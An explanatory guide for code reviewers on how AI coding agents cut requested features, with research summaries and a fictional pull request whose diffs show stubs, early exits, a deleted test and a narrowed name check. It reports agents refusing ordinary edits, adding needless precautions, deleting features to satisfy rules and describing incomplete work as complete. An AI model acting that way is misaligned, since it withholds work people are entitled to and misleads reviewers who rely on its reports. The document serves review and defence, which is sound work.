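# Reviewer checklists for spotting safety-motivated scope reduction in AI pull requests

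## What is safety-motivated scope reduction in a pull request?

Safety-motivated scope reduction happens when a coding agent, trying to obey an instruction about harm, misuse or security, delivers less working behaviour than it was asked for. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files and submits the result with little supervision. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before they are merged into the main version of the project. A requested feature may be missing, or present in name only, while the code around it looks careful and passes its tests.

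### From request to pull request

Copilot cloud agent, the coding agent of the code-hosting platform GitHub, illustrates how an AI pull request is usually made. A developer gives it a task through an issue (an entry in the project's list of things to fix or build), a comment or a chat message. According to GitHub, the system combines that task with "other relevant, contextual information" into a prompt, the text given to a language model. The agent then works alone in a temporary development environment, where it can explore the code, change files and run tests. Each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. When the agent finishes, it summarises its changes and updates the pull request's description.

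According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees a page with tabs for the description and discussion, the commits (the saved steps of the work), the results of automated checks, any findings from code scanning, and the diff, which shows line by line what the pull request adds and removes. None of these tabs contains the agent's full prompt or its reasoning.

A reviewer may still be able to find the agent's reasoning in its session logs. Since March 2026, every commit by GitHub's agent has included a link to the logs of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The reviewer has to leave the diff to read them, though, and may have to expand parts of them. The logs collapse the activity of subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task, by default, according to GitHub's *More visibility into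 Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026).

One approval rule widens the gap. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, so another reviewer must approve the pull request. This is a sensible guard against people approving their own requests, but it also means the deciding reviewer may know the request only from the description, which the agent wrote.

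### Where a safety instruction comes from

A safety instruction is any text that tells the agent to avoid harm, misuse or security flaws. It can come from the tool's maker, the project, or the person who sets the task.

The tool's maker can add text to the prompt that neither the requester nor the reviewer wrote. A hypothetical example is "Do not help to build software that collects personal data." The next section discusses a real example, a reminder about malware in Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding tool.

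Projects keep standing instructions for AI agents in files such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads, or AGENTS.md, a format shared by many agents. According to the AGENTS.md website, over 60,000 open-source projects use the format. The site suggests including a "Security considerations" section, which might say, for example, "Customer data must never leave the server." A large repository can hold many of these files, and the agent follows the one nearest to the code it is editing. The main OpenAI repository had 88 at the website's last count. The file that governed a change appears in the diff only if the pull request edits it. Owners of a GitHub organisation can also define instructions in the organisation's settings, outside the repository.

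Most project files contain no such rule. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found security instructions in 14.8% of 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories, and testing instructions in 75.9%. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate count of 12,110 rule files for the code editor Cursor, where about 4.4% of the classified instructions concerned security. These figures exclude text from the tool's maker, which can also apply to projects whose own files never mention security.

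The remaining source is the wording of the task. Suppose someone writes, "Add a page where staff can look up customers by phone number, and make sure nobody can abuse it." An agent could satisfy the last clause by adding a login check or limiting the number of searches, but it could also do so by leaving out the search by phone number. According to the AGENTS.md website, explicit user prompts override the file when the two conflict. That rule is little help here because the request and the caution are in the same sentence, and the difficulty is how broadly to read the caution.

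### Refusal, disclosed cut, undisclosed cut

A pull request reduces scope when it delivers less working behaviour than the request called for, or leaves less in place, whether or not the motive is safety. Reviewers can't establish this from the diff alone because they also need to know what was requested.

Suppose a user asks an agent to let staff export customer records to a spreadsheet, in a project whose instruction file has the line about customer data and the server. If the agent writes no export and explains why, that is an open refusal. If it builds an export that contains names and order totals, and says in the description that it left out email addresses and phone numbers because of the rule, that is a disclosed partial delivery. If it builds the same export but the description says only "Adds customer export", that is an undisclosed partial delivery. The diffs for the two partial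 deliveries can be identical.

An open refusal delays the team, but nobody mistakes it for a finished feature. If the agent delivers only part of the work and discloses what it left out, the reviewer can accept the cut or tell the agent that the rule was never meant for staff. If the agent doesn't disclose the gap, the reviewer has to find it, which is hard to do from the diff because a diff shows lines the agent deleted but not a column it never wrote.

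Running the code does not always expose the gap either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent confirmed all ten items, and the developer's next message reported a database error over a missing column. That error made the problem visible, but an export that opens without errors and has two fewer columns looks like a deliberate design decision.

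Anthropic's policy is that its Claude models should either help as well as they can or make clear where they fall short, according to a passage of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The closest measurements of how often agents in general disclose such shortfalls come from a different kind of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look into every file. It disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also refused outright the three tasks that involved code, all of which were framed as reviews of risk or security.

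No safety rule caused the skipped files in that experiment, and the agents were reading code or documents, so the rates do not carry over to pull requests. Still, agents that leave work undone in a pull request will probably often fail to mention it, even when the prompt invites them to. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These few cases suggest that a reviewer can believe an admitted gap but needs to check a claim of completeness.

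Studies of real software development seem to disagree about how far to trust an agent's description of its work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise found descriptions generally consistent with their diffs. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from agents to developers.

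Much of the gap between the two studies' figures comes from their methods. Gong and colleagues' score checks whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions are among those changed, and whether its language fits the type of task. The reduced customer export would pass all three checks. Gong and colleagues warn that the score may miss subtle mismatches, and in their validation sample it caught about 55% of the mismatches that human annotators had marked. Yang and colleagues' annotators instead compared individual claims with the record of what the agent had done, although the reports they read came from working sessions and were not necessarily pull request descriptions. The low figure is therefore some evidence that few descriptions have little to do with their diffs, but much weaker evidence that few descriptions name the right feature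 and omit what it lacks.

### Why the tests stay green

An automated test runs code and compares the result with an expected one. Developers call a test suite green when every test passes. A suite can reveal lost behaviour only if at least one test checks for that behaviour and the pull request leaves that check in place.

Often no such test exists. If the request was for a new feature, the existing tests won't detect that it is missing, and agents frequently add no tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents had changed the code that tests are meant to exercise, and 50.4% of them changed no tests. Among the merged pull requests that the researchers could build and measure, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of those Python pull requests,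 the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

Lines that raise errors were tested less often than most other kinds. Tests never ran 67.5% of the newly added error-raising statements in Java, or 82.3% of those in Python. An agent that builds a refusal into a function may well write it as one of these statements. Dipongkor and colleagues counted only added lines, so their figures don't show how often a removed behaviour had been covered by a test.

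If a test covered the behaviour, the agent may have changed that test in the same pull request. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a contribution can add, modify or delete tests. When narrowing a function makes a test fail, the agent can restore the old behaviour or rewrite the test to expect the narrower behaviour. Either would satisfy the sample instruction file on the AGENTS.md website, which tells agents to fix errors until "the whole suite is green". Dipongkor and colleagues found a small group of Java pull requests in which the agents' test changes did not increase coverage, although there was room to do so. In those pull requests, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Some of the deletions may have been appropriate, since a team that removes a feature also removes its tests.

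Even a test written for the right feature can pass when part of that feature is missing. Yang and colleagues describe a database task in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to receive the same indexes, the structures that speed up searches. Two tests checked for this and passed, and the agent reported all tasks complete. But for tables whose keys already had a certain form, the function returned before the step that ensured the indexes. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents that could see the scoring tests while they worked put what the tests looked for into a throwaway demonstration and left the requested library unused or unwritten. Neither case had anything to do with safety, but both show that passing tests are weak evidence that the requested code exists.

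By default, GitHub does not run a project's automated workflows on Copilot's changes until someone approves the run. Until then, a reviewer may have only the agent's own report that the tests pass.

### The edit and the motive

A diff shows what changed but not why. The agent may have left columns out of the customer export because of the line about customer data. It could equally have misread the request, reached its 59-minute session limit, or had a resource blocked by its firewall.

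Training could also cause this kind of scope reduction, without leaving an instruction for anyone to find. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from teaching models to either comply fully or refuse to judging whether their output is safe, since some requests can be answered safely at a high level. If that habit carries over into code, an agent could narrow a feature even though nobody told it to be careful, but whether it does carry over is a guess.

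The reviewer first checks for behaviour that is missing without anyone having asked for the cut. It may have worked before the change, or the request may have called for it. The reviewer can tell by comparing the request, the old code and the new code. A later section covers the forms these losses take in a diff.

The safety motive is then a hypothesis that reviewers can test against the session logs, the project's instruction file and the wording of the task. The remedy depends on the cause. A narrower rule may prevent the next cut if a broad rule caused this one, but rewording the rule won't help if the session ran out of time. Sometimes the agent has read the rule correctly. If the project did mean to keep customers' phone numbers out of spreadsheets, the code is right, but the pull request should have disclosed the omission.

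## Do coding agents cut features to satisfy a rule?

Coding agents do sometimes cut features to satisfy a rule. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked three models to find and fix problems in pull requests, and they deleted the new feature in 10% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. The rules in that experiment mostly concerned how a project organises its code, not safety. The evidence on safety is limited to a few user reports, mostly of agents that openly refused to work, and a study of older models whose code lost functionality when researchers pushed them to write secure code.

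### A malware reminder that agents read as a ban on editing

In April 2026, Claude Code was adding a reminder about malware to the model's context each time the model read a file. An April copy of *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list of the prompts built into the tool, describes the reminder as instructions for "analyzing malware without improving or augmenting it".

The reminder was less clear than that description. It contained an instruction to consider whether the file was malware and another to refuse to improve or augment the code. The refusal instruction did not repeat the condition that the code be malicious, so an agent could take it to cover every file it opened.

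In issue 49363 on Claude Code's public issue tracker, a user reported that three of their five subagents had refused to edit. The user estimated the refusal rate at 40–60%, but five subagents are too few to establish a rate.

In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the issue, the person who posted the link described the same behaviour in Claude Managed Agents, a related Anthropic service. The agent would examine a file, conclude that it was not malware, and still decline to write any code. If that account is accurate, the agent judged the file correctly but misread what the reminder prohibited. Another user told Claude that the code was not malware, and it then stopped scanning those files.

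Anthropic may have removed the reminder since then. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates the version in the issue, 2.1.111, to 16 April, and the notes for the next three releases mention no change to the reminder. By 22 June, the reminder was no longer among the system reminders in *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), which the software company Piebald extracts from the program's code, but Anthropic could instead have renamed the text or moved it elsewhere.

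Users of other tools have reported similar behaviour. In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking for a subagent to check their own web pages for bugs, edge cases and security issues. The subagent stopped at once, with a message that its guidelines prohibited vulnerability analysis "on concrete targets". Bolt, a service for building apps with AI, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was malicious and then paused or failed to finish. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and did not link it to the Claude Code reminder.

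Users could see most of these failures because the agent stopped. A failure could be harder to see if a main agent divides a feature among several subagents, some of them refuse, and the main agent submits what the others produced. The pull request would then lack part of the feature, and the reviewer would depend on the main agent to say so. None of these users describes this happening.

### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

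Wynter's experiment comes closer to the hidden cut, because the agents finished their work and committed the result. Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to a copy of one of ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted faults, and five had none. Most of the faults broke a project rule that a reader could not learn from the code alone. For example, a module that handled data imported part of the web interface, which the project's structure did not allow, and a new command lacked a required test.

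Three Anthropic models made the repairs through Claude Code: Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest). Each model attempted each pull request five times under each condition, for a total of 125 runs on the faulty pull requests per model and condition.

In the first condition, the agents worked without outside help. Their instructions were to review the pull request against the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems it introduced, and keep the change minimal. Wynter counted the feature as removed if the planted faults were gone, along with the code in at least one non-test file that the pull request had added. For two pull requests whose feature was a renaming, undoing the renaming also counted.

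Haiku removed the feature in 13 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Fable in 44. In most of these runs, the fault was in a newly added file. Deleting that file technically fixes the problem the pull request introduced, and it takes much less work than reorganising the code. Fable deleted the file in 24 of its 45 runs on pull requests that broke an architecture rule. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take large actions, but did not test this.

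Such a deletion can be hard to see on GitHub. The diff compares the end result with the main version of the project, so a file that one commit adds and a later commit deletes does not appear in it.

Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of its 25 runs on clean pull requests and edited the code in the other 20. Sonnet edited the code in all 25 of its clean runs and Haiku in 16. Wynter interprets this to mean that agents take an instruction to "review and fix any problems" as a sign that problems exist. This matters for safety instructions because they also direct an agent to look for problems. The clean sample is small, though. Each pull request had five runs, so all five deletions could have come from a single pull request.

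The scoring rule is also imperfect. If an agent moved the new code into an existing file and deleted the original file, the rule could count the feature as removed even though it still worked. The rule could also count a feature as kept because its file survived, even if the feature's main behaviour was missing.

### What changed when agents were told to keep the feature

In the second condition, a commercial checker called CodeAssure gave the agent a list of violations. The list included the location of each violation and what the repair should achieve, but not the repair itself. This condition is closer to how an agent works under an explicit rule, because the agent no longer had to guess what was wrong.

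CodeAssure also has a deletion check, which gives the agent feedback when a file added by the pull request has disappeared. Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and off. The table shows the number of runs, out of 125, in which each model removed the feature.

| Model | No outside help | Violations listed, deletion check off | Violations listed, deletion check on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
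| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, a precise list of violations substantially reduced deletions only for Fable. It made little difference for Sonnet, and Haiku removed more features with the list than it had without help.

The deletion check had a much larger effect. Turning it on raised the share of runs in which Sonnet eliminated the planted faults and kept the new files from 74% to 94%. The share in which it eliminated the faults, with or without keeping the files, barely changed, from 97% to 96%. Sonnet could therefore make most of these repairs without deleting the feature, but it had often deleted the feature when the check was off.

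The result for Fable is less certain. The agents had no compiler, and nine of Fable's rewrites in one project did not compile. When Wynter excluded repairs that failed to compile or lost their feature, the check raised Fable's repair rate by 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The check also raised the average cost of a change by 13% to 42%, depending on the model.

Even with the check on, nine runs ended with the feature removed. In six, CodeAssure reported the deletion, but the agent did not restore the feature before its session ended. In another, Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check did not cover.

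A check for missing files also cannot detect behaviour that disappears from inside a file. Wynter's team looked more closely at 851 runs that had counted as repaired across all the conditions, and 75 failed. Of these, 50 did not compile, 21 still had the file but had lost the new behaviour, and four contained stubs, which are functions that keep their name but do no real work.

The 21 in-place removals came from two Python pull requests in which a file that defined data formats imported code from a part of the program it was not supposed to depend on. The import supported a validator, a function that checks whether input is acceptable. The agents removed the validator and did not apply its check anywhere else. Every version compiled and satisfied the rule, but the project lost an input check. Eight of the 21 removals occurred with the deletion check on. In-place removals are probably the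 experiment's closest parallel to a cut that a reviewer would miss, because the file is still there and the violation is gone.

General review comments from another AI system did not prevent deletion either. Wynter replaced CodeAssure's list with comments from GitHub Copilot's code review and ran Haiku and Sonnet 72 times each. Haiku removed the feature in 13 runs and Sonnet in 9. Copilot had no custom instructions about the projects' rules, but it could see the instruction files and contributor guides already in the repositories.

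Permission settings may matter too. In an earlier study by Wynter, deleting a file required approval, and nobody was present to give it. Agents given CodeAssure's findings repaired 91% to 100% of the changes. Wynter thinks the restriction may partly explain why the later results differed, but the two studies used different sets of changes and the earlier one used an older Sonnet model.

All of these figures warrant caution. Wynter's company develops CodeAssure, and the results favour that product by showing both a serious problem and an effective remedy. The outcome of every run and the analysis code are public, but outsiders can obtain the diffs and the exact instructions only under a confidentiality agreement. Wynter's team inspected the diffs of the apparent repairs, but nobody did a blinded audit, in which the inspectors would not know which condition had produced each diff. The experiment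 also had no human reviewers, so it does not show how many deletions a reviewer would have caught.

The main obstacle to applying the results to safety instructions is the kind of rule studied, because an agent may treat a rule about harm quite differently. One project did ban "unsafe" code in a particular directory. In the programming language Rust, that term means code that bypasses some of the language's protections against memory errors. Wynter does not report separate deletion figures for that rule. The other examples cover matters such as which module may use which, where a program may print messages, and which changes need tests.

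### Code that is secure because it does nothing

Research on secure code generation is closer to the safety motive, although it did not involve coding agents. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) evaluated four techniques for making language models write code with fewer vulnerabilities. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on examples of secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the prompt and steers the model towards secure output as it writes. PromSec scans the code for vulnerabilities and revises the prompt until the scanner finds none.

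Earlier evaluations had usually measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. A technique could therefore score well on both by producing useless code for the security tasks and working code for the functionality tasks. Dai and colleagues measured both properties on the same code. They used two collections of Python tasks, one of 1,140 and one of 1,201, with unit tests for each. They checked the code for vulnerabilities with three scanning programs and two language models.

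Dai and colleagues found that the techniques often improved security at the expense of functionality, and that many made the original model worse when security and functionality were considered together. Sometimes the techniques removed the vulnerable lines without replacing them. In other cases they produced code unrelated to the task, which Dai and colleagues call "garbage code". A reviewer would probably notice garbage code, since it does not resemble the requested feature. Removed lines are easier to miss because the remaining code can look like a simpler version of the right answer.

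In one extreme example, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to write a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its first version passed all the unit tests but had a vulnerability. It used a directory name supplied from outside without checking it, so an attacker could have reached restricted directories. With CodeGuard+ applied, the model produced only the import statements and the line that declares the function, code that passes every security test because it does nothing.

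These results are weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same. Dai and colleagues chose small or older models, including CodeLlama-7B and StarCoder-1B, to match earlier research. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o only with PromSec. Each task was to write a single function, with no repository to explore. SVEN and SafeCoder also changed the model itself rather than giving an unchanged model a safety instruction.

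### Why deletion satisfies a rule

Many rules, including most safety rules, prohibit something, and the obvious way to check them is to look for the prohibited thing. Deleting code removes any violation it contained, so a check that looks only for violations gives a deletion the same result as a careful repair.

Counting a removed feature as a fix can change which model appears better. In Wynter's experiment, the planted faults were gone in 80% of Fable's unaided runs and 72% of Sonnet's. But when Wynter excluded runs in which the model had removed the feature, Fable's rate fell to 45% and Sonnet's to 47%. A team that checked only whether the faults were gone would have preferred Fable, even though it removed features more often.

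The problem is older than language models. In 2015, Qi and colleagues presented Kali, an automatic program-repair tool that could only remove functionality, yet its patches could pass the tests that researchers used to judge repairs. Kali had to satisfy a test suite rather than a rule, but the weakness was the same, because the tests did not require the program to keep the behaviour that Kali removed.

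A better measure has to require both the absence of the violation and the presence of the feature. Dai and colleagues propose a score that does this. For a single piece of code, it is

score = *s* × (e^*p* − 1) / (e − 1)

where *s* is 1 if the code has no detected vulnerability and 0 if it has one, *p* is the share of unit tests that the code passes, and e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. Secure code that passes every test scores 1. Secure code that passes half of them scores about 0.38, and an empty function that passes none scores 0. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, perfect security cannot compensate for missing behaviour. The score is only as good as the tests, however.

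An agent can make the same cut for two reasons, which need different remedies. In the customer export example, the rule is that customer data must never leave the server. One agent might read this as a ban on all exports, including those for staff, much as some of Claude's agents took a warning about malware as a ban on editing. A clearer rule would help that agent. Another might understand that the rule concerns only certain destinations, but find it easier to drop the phone numbers than to restrict where the file can go. That agent also needs to know which behaviour it must preserve. Wynter's results support this second remedy, since Sonnet and Haiku kept far more features once the checker treated a deleted file as a fault in its own right.

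### How often safety instructions have this effect

Nobody can estimate from this evidence how often a safety instruction causes a coding agent to cut a feature in ordinary work. The Claude Code reports came from people who had encountered the problem, and they don't include a count of the sessions that went normally. Wynter's rates come from pull requests in which most of the new features had planted faults, and from agents asked to repair those features rather than build them.

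It is unclear whether safety rules would produce more or fewer deletions than the rules Wynter used. Caution learned in training could lead agents to delete more. But they could also delete less, because an agent can often satisfy a safety rule by adding a safeguard, whereas it must remove a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program.

An experiment could settle this by giving agents the same feature requests with and without a safety rule, then testing for behaviour the researchers had specified in advance. Agents would need to be able to fulfil every request without breaking the rule. Otherwise, the researchers would count correct obedience as an unwanted cut.

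## What do these cuts look like in a diff?

In a diff, a cut can look like a rewritten function, a new condition that returns early, a stricter input check, a missing option, or a comment where code should be. Each of these has a legitimate version that looks almost the same. If the agent never wrote a requested behaviour, no line in the diff shows the omission.

### An invented pull request

The example in this section is fictional. A company keeps its customer records in a web service written in Python. The project's instruction file contains the sentence "Handle personal data safely." A member of staff writes an issue and assigns it to a coding agent:

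> Add CSV export to the export command, and put a CSV download link on the customer page. Email a copy of the file to whoever ran the export. Please also tidy up the delete code, which is hard to follow.

CSV is a plain-text table format that spreadsheet programs can open. The agent submits a pull request with this description:

> Adds CSV export, simplifies customer deletion and strengthens the handling of personal data.

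All the tests pass, and much of the diff is sound, including a working CSV writer that the agent wrote and tested. The agent also made five edits that removed or withheld behaviour, and the pull request description mentions none of them.

This instruction is vaguer than the earlier rule that customer data must never leave the server, because it doesn't name anything the agent must avoid. The service exists to hold personal data, so an agent could treat the instruction as a reason to restrict almost any part of the service.

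In the diffs below, a minus sign marks a line the agent removed and a plus sign marks a line it added. The other lines did not change.

### A delete function that no longer deletes

The issue asked for tidier delete code, and the agent made it much shorter:

```diff
 def delete_customer(customer_id):
-    customer = db.get(customer_id)
-    if customer is None:
-        return error("No such customer")
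-    db.delete_orders(customer_id)
-    db.delete(customer_id)
-    return ok("Customer deleted")
+    """Delete a customer and their orders."""
+    return error("Deletion is not available")
```

This function is a stub. Staff can still press the delete button, but the record stays in the database. The function's name is unchanged, and its new description still reads as though it deletes the record.

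To a reviewer who expects a tidy-up, replacing six lines with two looks roughly like one. The refusal also seems prudent because nobody can undo a deletion. But the refusal arguably makes the service worse at handling personal data, since the company can no longer use the service to erase a customer's records on request.

The legitimate edit that most resembles this one moves the work elsewhere:

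```diff
 def delete_customer(customer_id):
-    customer = db.get(customer_id)
-    if customer is None:
-        return error("No such customer")
-    db.delete_orders(customer_id)
-    db.delete(customer_id)
-    return ok("Customer deleted")
+    return records.remove(customer_id)
```

Here the reviewer can open `records.remove` and check that it deletes the customer and the orders. A team may also retire a feature on purpose, and then someone should be able to point to the decision.

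The quickest way to tell these edits apart is to create a test customer, delete it and look it up again, rather than trace the code through several files. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way" to validate a change.

A stub can be even less conspicuous if the agent leaves the old code in place:

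```diff
 def delete_customer(customer_id):
+    return error("Deletion is not available")
     customer = db.get(customer_id)
     if customer is None:
         return error("No such customer")
```

The function returns at the first line, so nothing below it runs. The diff adds one line and removes none, and a reviewer who skims it will see the familiar delete code underneath.

Searching for typical stub wording catches some cases. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels a function incomplete if its body is empty, if it raises an error with a message such as "not implemented", or if it pairs a return statement with a comment such as "TODO". A function that returns the same value for every input is not automatically labelled incomplete, because that may be the intended behaviour. These rules could miss the invented delete function, because its message is written for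 users and contains none of the listed phrases. That function is also harder to notice than the empty one that Dai and colleagues found.

A stub also doesn't show that the agent was being cautious. *Decalage* (2026) compared the code that several small language models wrote with a general prompt and with a prompt about security. The models left 27.8% of functions as stubs with the general prompt and 28.5% with the security prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. These rates don't apply to commercial coding agents, which use much stronger models; none of the models tested produced code that compiled in more than 22% of cases. But the comparison suggests that weak models leave most of their stubs for reasons unrelated to a request for security.

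### A search that gives up on email addresses

The second edit adds three lines to the search function:

```diff
 def search(query):
+    # Avoid exposing personal data through search
+    if "@" in query:
+        return []
     return db.find(query, fields=["name", "email", "phone"])
```

This early exit returns an empty list when staff search for a customer by email address, which used to work. An empty list is also the correct result when no such customer exists, so staff can't tell that the search didn't run. They might tell an existing customer that no account exists, or create a duplicate record.

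The reviewer sees a short check at the top of a function, with a comment explaining it. Many programmers write functions this way because handling bad input first keeps the rest of the code simple. The line that searches the email field is unchanged, so it is easy to assume that email search still works.

In the same pull request, the agent deleted this test:

```diff
-def test_search_by_email():
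-    add_customer(name="Ann Lee", email="ann@example.com")
-    assert len(search("ann@example.com")) == 1
```

The test adds a customer and checks that searching for her address finds one record. It would have failed after the edit. With the test gone, the remaining tests pass, including one that searches by name.

A deleted test deserves attention but doesn't prove a cut. *Testing with Coding Agents* summarises an earlier comparison, by the same team, of 6,582 pull requests made with agents and 3,122 made without them. When the tests changed along with the code, the agent pull requests more often added tests, while the others more often modified or deleted existing ones. Deleting tests is therefore a normal part of human maintenance. This deletion is suspicious because nobody asked the agent to remove email search.

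The reviewer can also check quickly by restoring the deleted test and running it on the new code, which would reveal the lost behaviour. Without such a test, the reviewer can search for an email address known to be in the test data.

Some early exits are right, such as returning an empty list when the query is blank or refusing a user who lacks permission to see contact details. These catch requests that have no useful answer or that the user isn't entitled to make. But the condition in the invented search catches every request that contains an email address, whoever makes it.

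A reviewer may not be able to tell from the three added lines whether a check like this is justified, because that can depend on a single fact elsewhere in the project. If the search page is public, a stranger could use it to find out whether a particular person is a customer, so some restriction would make sense. If only staff can reach the page, the restriction mostly prevents them from doing their work.

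*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of dependence with 200 pairs of coding tasks. The two versions in each pair differed by one fact, such as whether a particular failure could occur. The fact made a precaution unnecessary in one version, but was missing or reversed in the other, so it no longer ruled the precaution out. The researchers stated the fact but never told the agent what to do about it. Across eight models, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the tool that ran it.

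Those precautions included extra checks, backups and repeated tests. Many of them would not have removed any behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often features were lost. They do give reviewers a reason to ask what failure a condition prevents and whether that failure can happen in the code under review.

### Why agents add conditions when nobody mentions safety

The comment above the early exit mentions personal data, which points to a safety motive. Without that comment, the same code could have been written to stop a crash. Suppose the old search crashed on some email addresses, and a developer pasted the error message into the agent's prompt. Returning an empty list whenever the query contains an "@" would stop the crash.

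In *Good Software Doesn't Double Check*, Boris the Brave (2026) describes this habit from experience. Agents can focus so narrowly on the current problem that they wrap a failing function in error handling or check for states that should be impossible. He warns that these additions are easy to mistake for defensive coding, which means writing programs that withstand unexpected input. His remedy is strict typing, which lets a reader see that the program is already in a valid state and needs no further check.

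Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, measured a related habit. They examined fixes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the fix that human developers wrote, and the researchers compared what the humans had deleted with what the models had deleted. For a single task, they calculated

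deletion recall = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|

where *G* is the set of lines that the developers deleted and *M* is the set that the model deleted. If the developers deleted ten lines and the model deleted six of those ten, the recall is 60%. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% to 71.7%.

The models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines that the developers had deleted, but removed the exact line in at most 51.6% of cases. They often kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern "Guard-and-Go" and found it in 494 of 1,703 fixes that passed the tests (29.0%).

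In the most common form of the pattern, a new condition handles the case in the bug report, and the old code still handles everything else. In another form, the program first checks whether something it needs is missing and returns a default value if so. A third form catches errors from the old code and returns a default. The last two can look very much like the invented search edit, but they came from ordinary bug reports.

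The comparison has limits. The developers' fix is not always the only correct one, so a model that keeps a line may have solved the problem another way. Also, a language model assigned the labels. It had to quote lines from the code as evidence, but one of the researchers checked only 50 of the labels for the individual forms.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore tested deletion more directly. For 34 tasks in which the developers had deleted a lot of code, they added a check that failed if an important piece of it remained. Four newer models made 136 attempts in total. Of these, 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 also passed the new check.

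They then built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks from real projects in which the only correct edit is a deletion. The model receives the whole file and a short request to remove something. Of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, at 79.0%, and the weakest had 18.0%. The researchers chose difficult cases, each with at least three separate places to cut, so a typical clean-up request would probably produce fewer failures.

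The strongest models rarely wrapped code in a condition when plainly asked to delete it. In 12% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures on the benchmark (about five of the 200 tasks), the model added something and kept the code it should have removed. The same was true of 21% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures (about eleven tasks). More often, Opus deleted only part of what it should have, and GPT-5.6 Sol deleted too much. Wrapping code in a condition seems more common among models fixing a bug than among strong models told to delete something.

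Telling the models not to use workarounds hardly helped. In a follow-up with five models, telling them to remove the code completely and not to use conditions, fallbacks or disabled code changed success rates by no more than 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even with those lines, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly by changing too much after it had removed the right code.

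These results seem compatible with those of Wynter, whose agents often deleted whole features. Those agents could delete a newly added file, whereas the models that Ebrahimi and colleagues studied had to cut particular lines out of established code. The same agent could plausibly behave both ways. In the invented pull request, it might delete a new export file that seems to break a rule but leave obsolete lines in the old deletion code behind a condition.

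None of the tasks in the deletion study involved a safety instruction. Luo and colleagues went further by removing the instruction files for coding assistants from their projects and keeping prohibitions out of the task descriptions, but agents still added unnecessary precautions. A reviewer who finds an unexplained condition can therefore object that it removes behaviour, but cannot assume that a safety rule caused it.

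### A name check that rejects real names

The agent also rewrote the check that runs when staff save a customer's name:

```diff
 def valid_name(name):
-    return bool(name) and all(c.isalpha() or c in " '-" for c in name)
+    return re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z ]{1,50}", name) is not None
```

The old version accepted letters from any alphabet, along with spaces, apostrophes and hyphens. The new one accepts only spaces and the unaccented letters A to Z, up to 50 characters. It rejects Zoë because of the "ë" and O'Brien because of the apostrophe.

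Existing customers are affected too. If the service checks the name every time it saves a record, staff can no longer update the phone number of a customer called Zoë.

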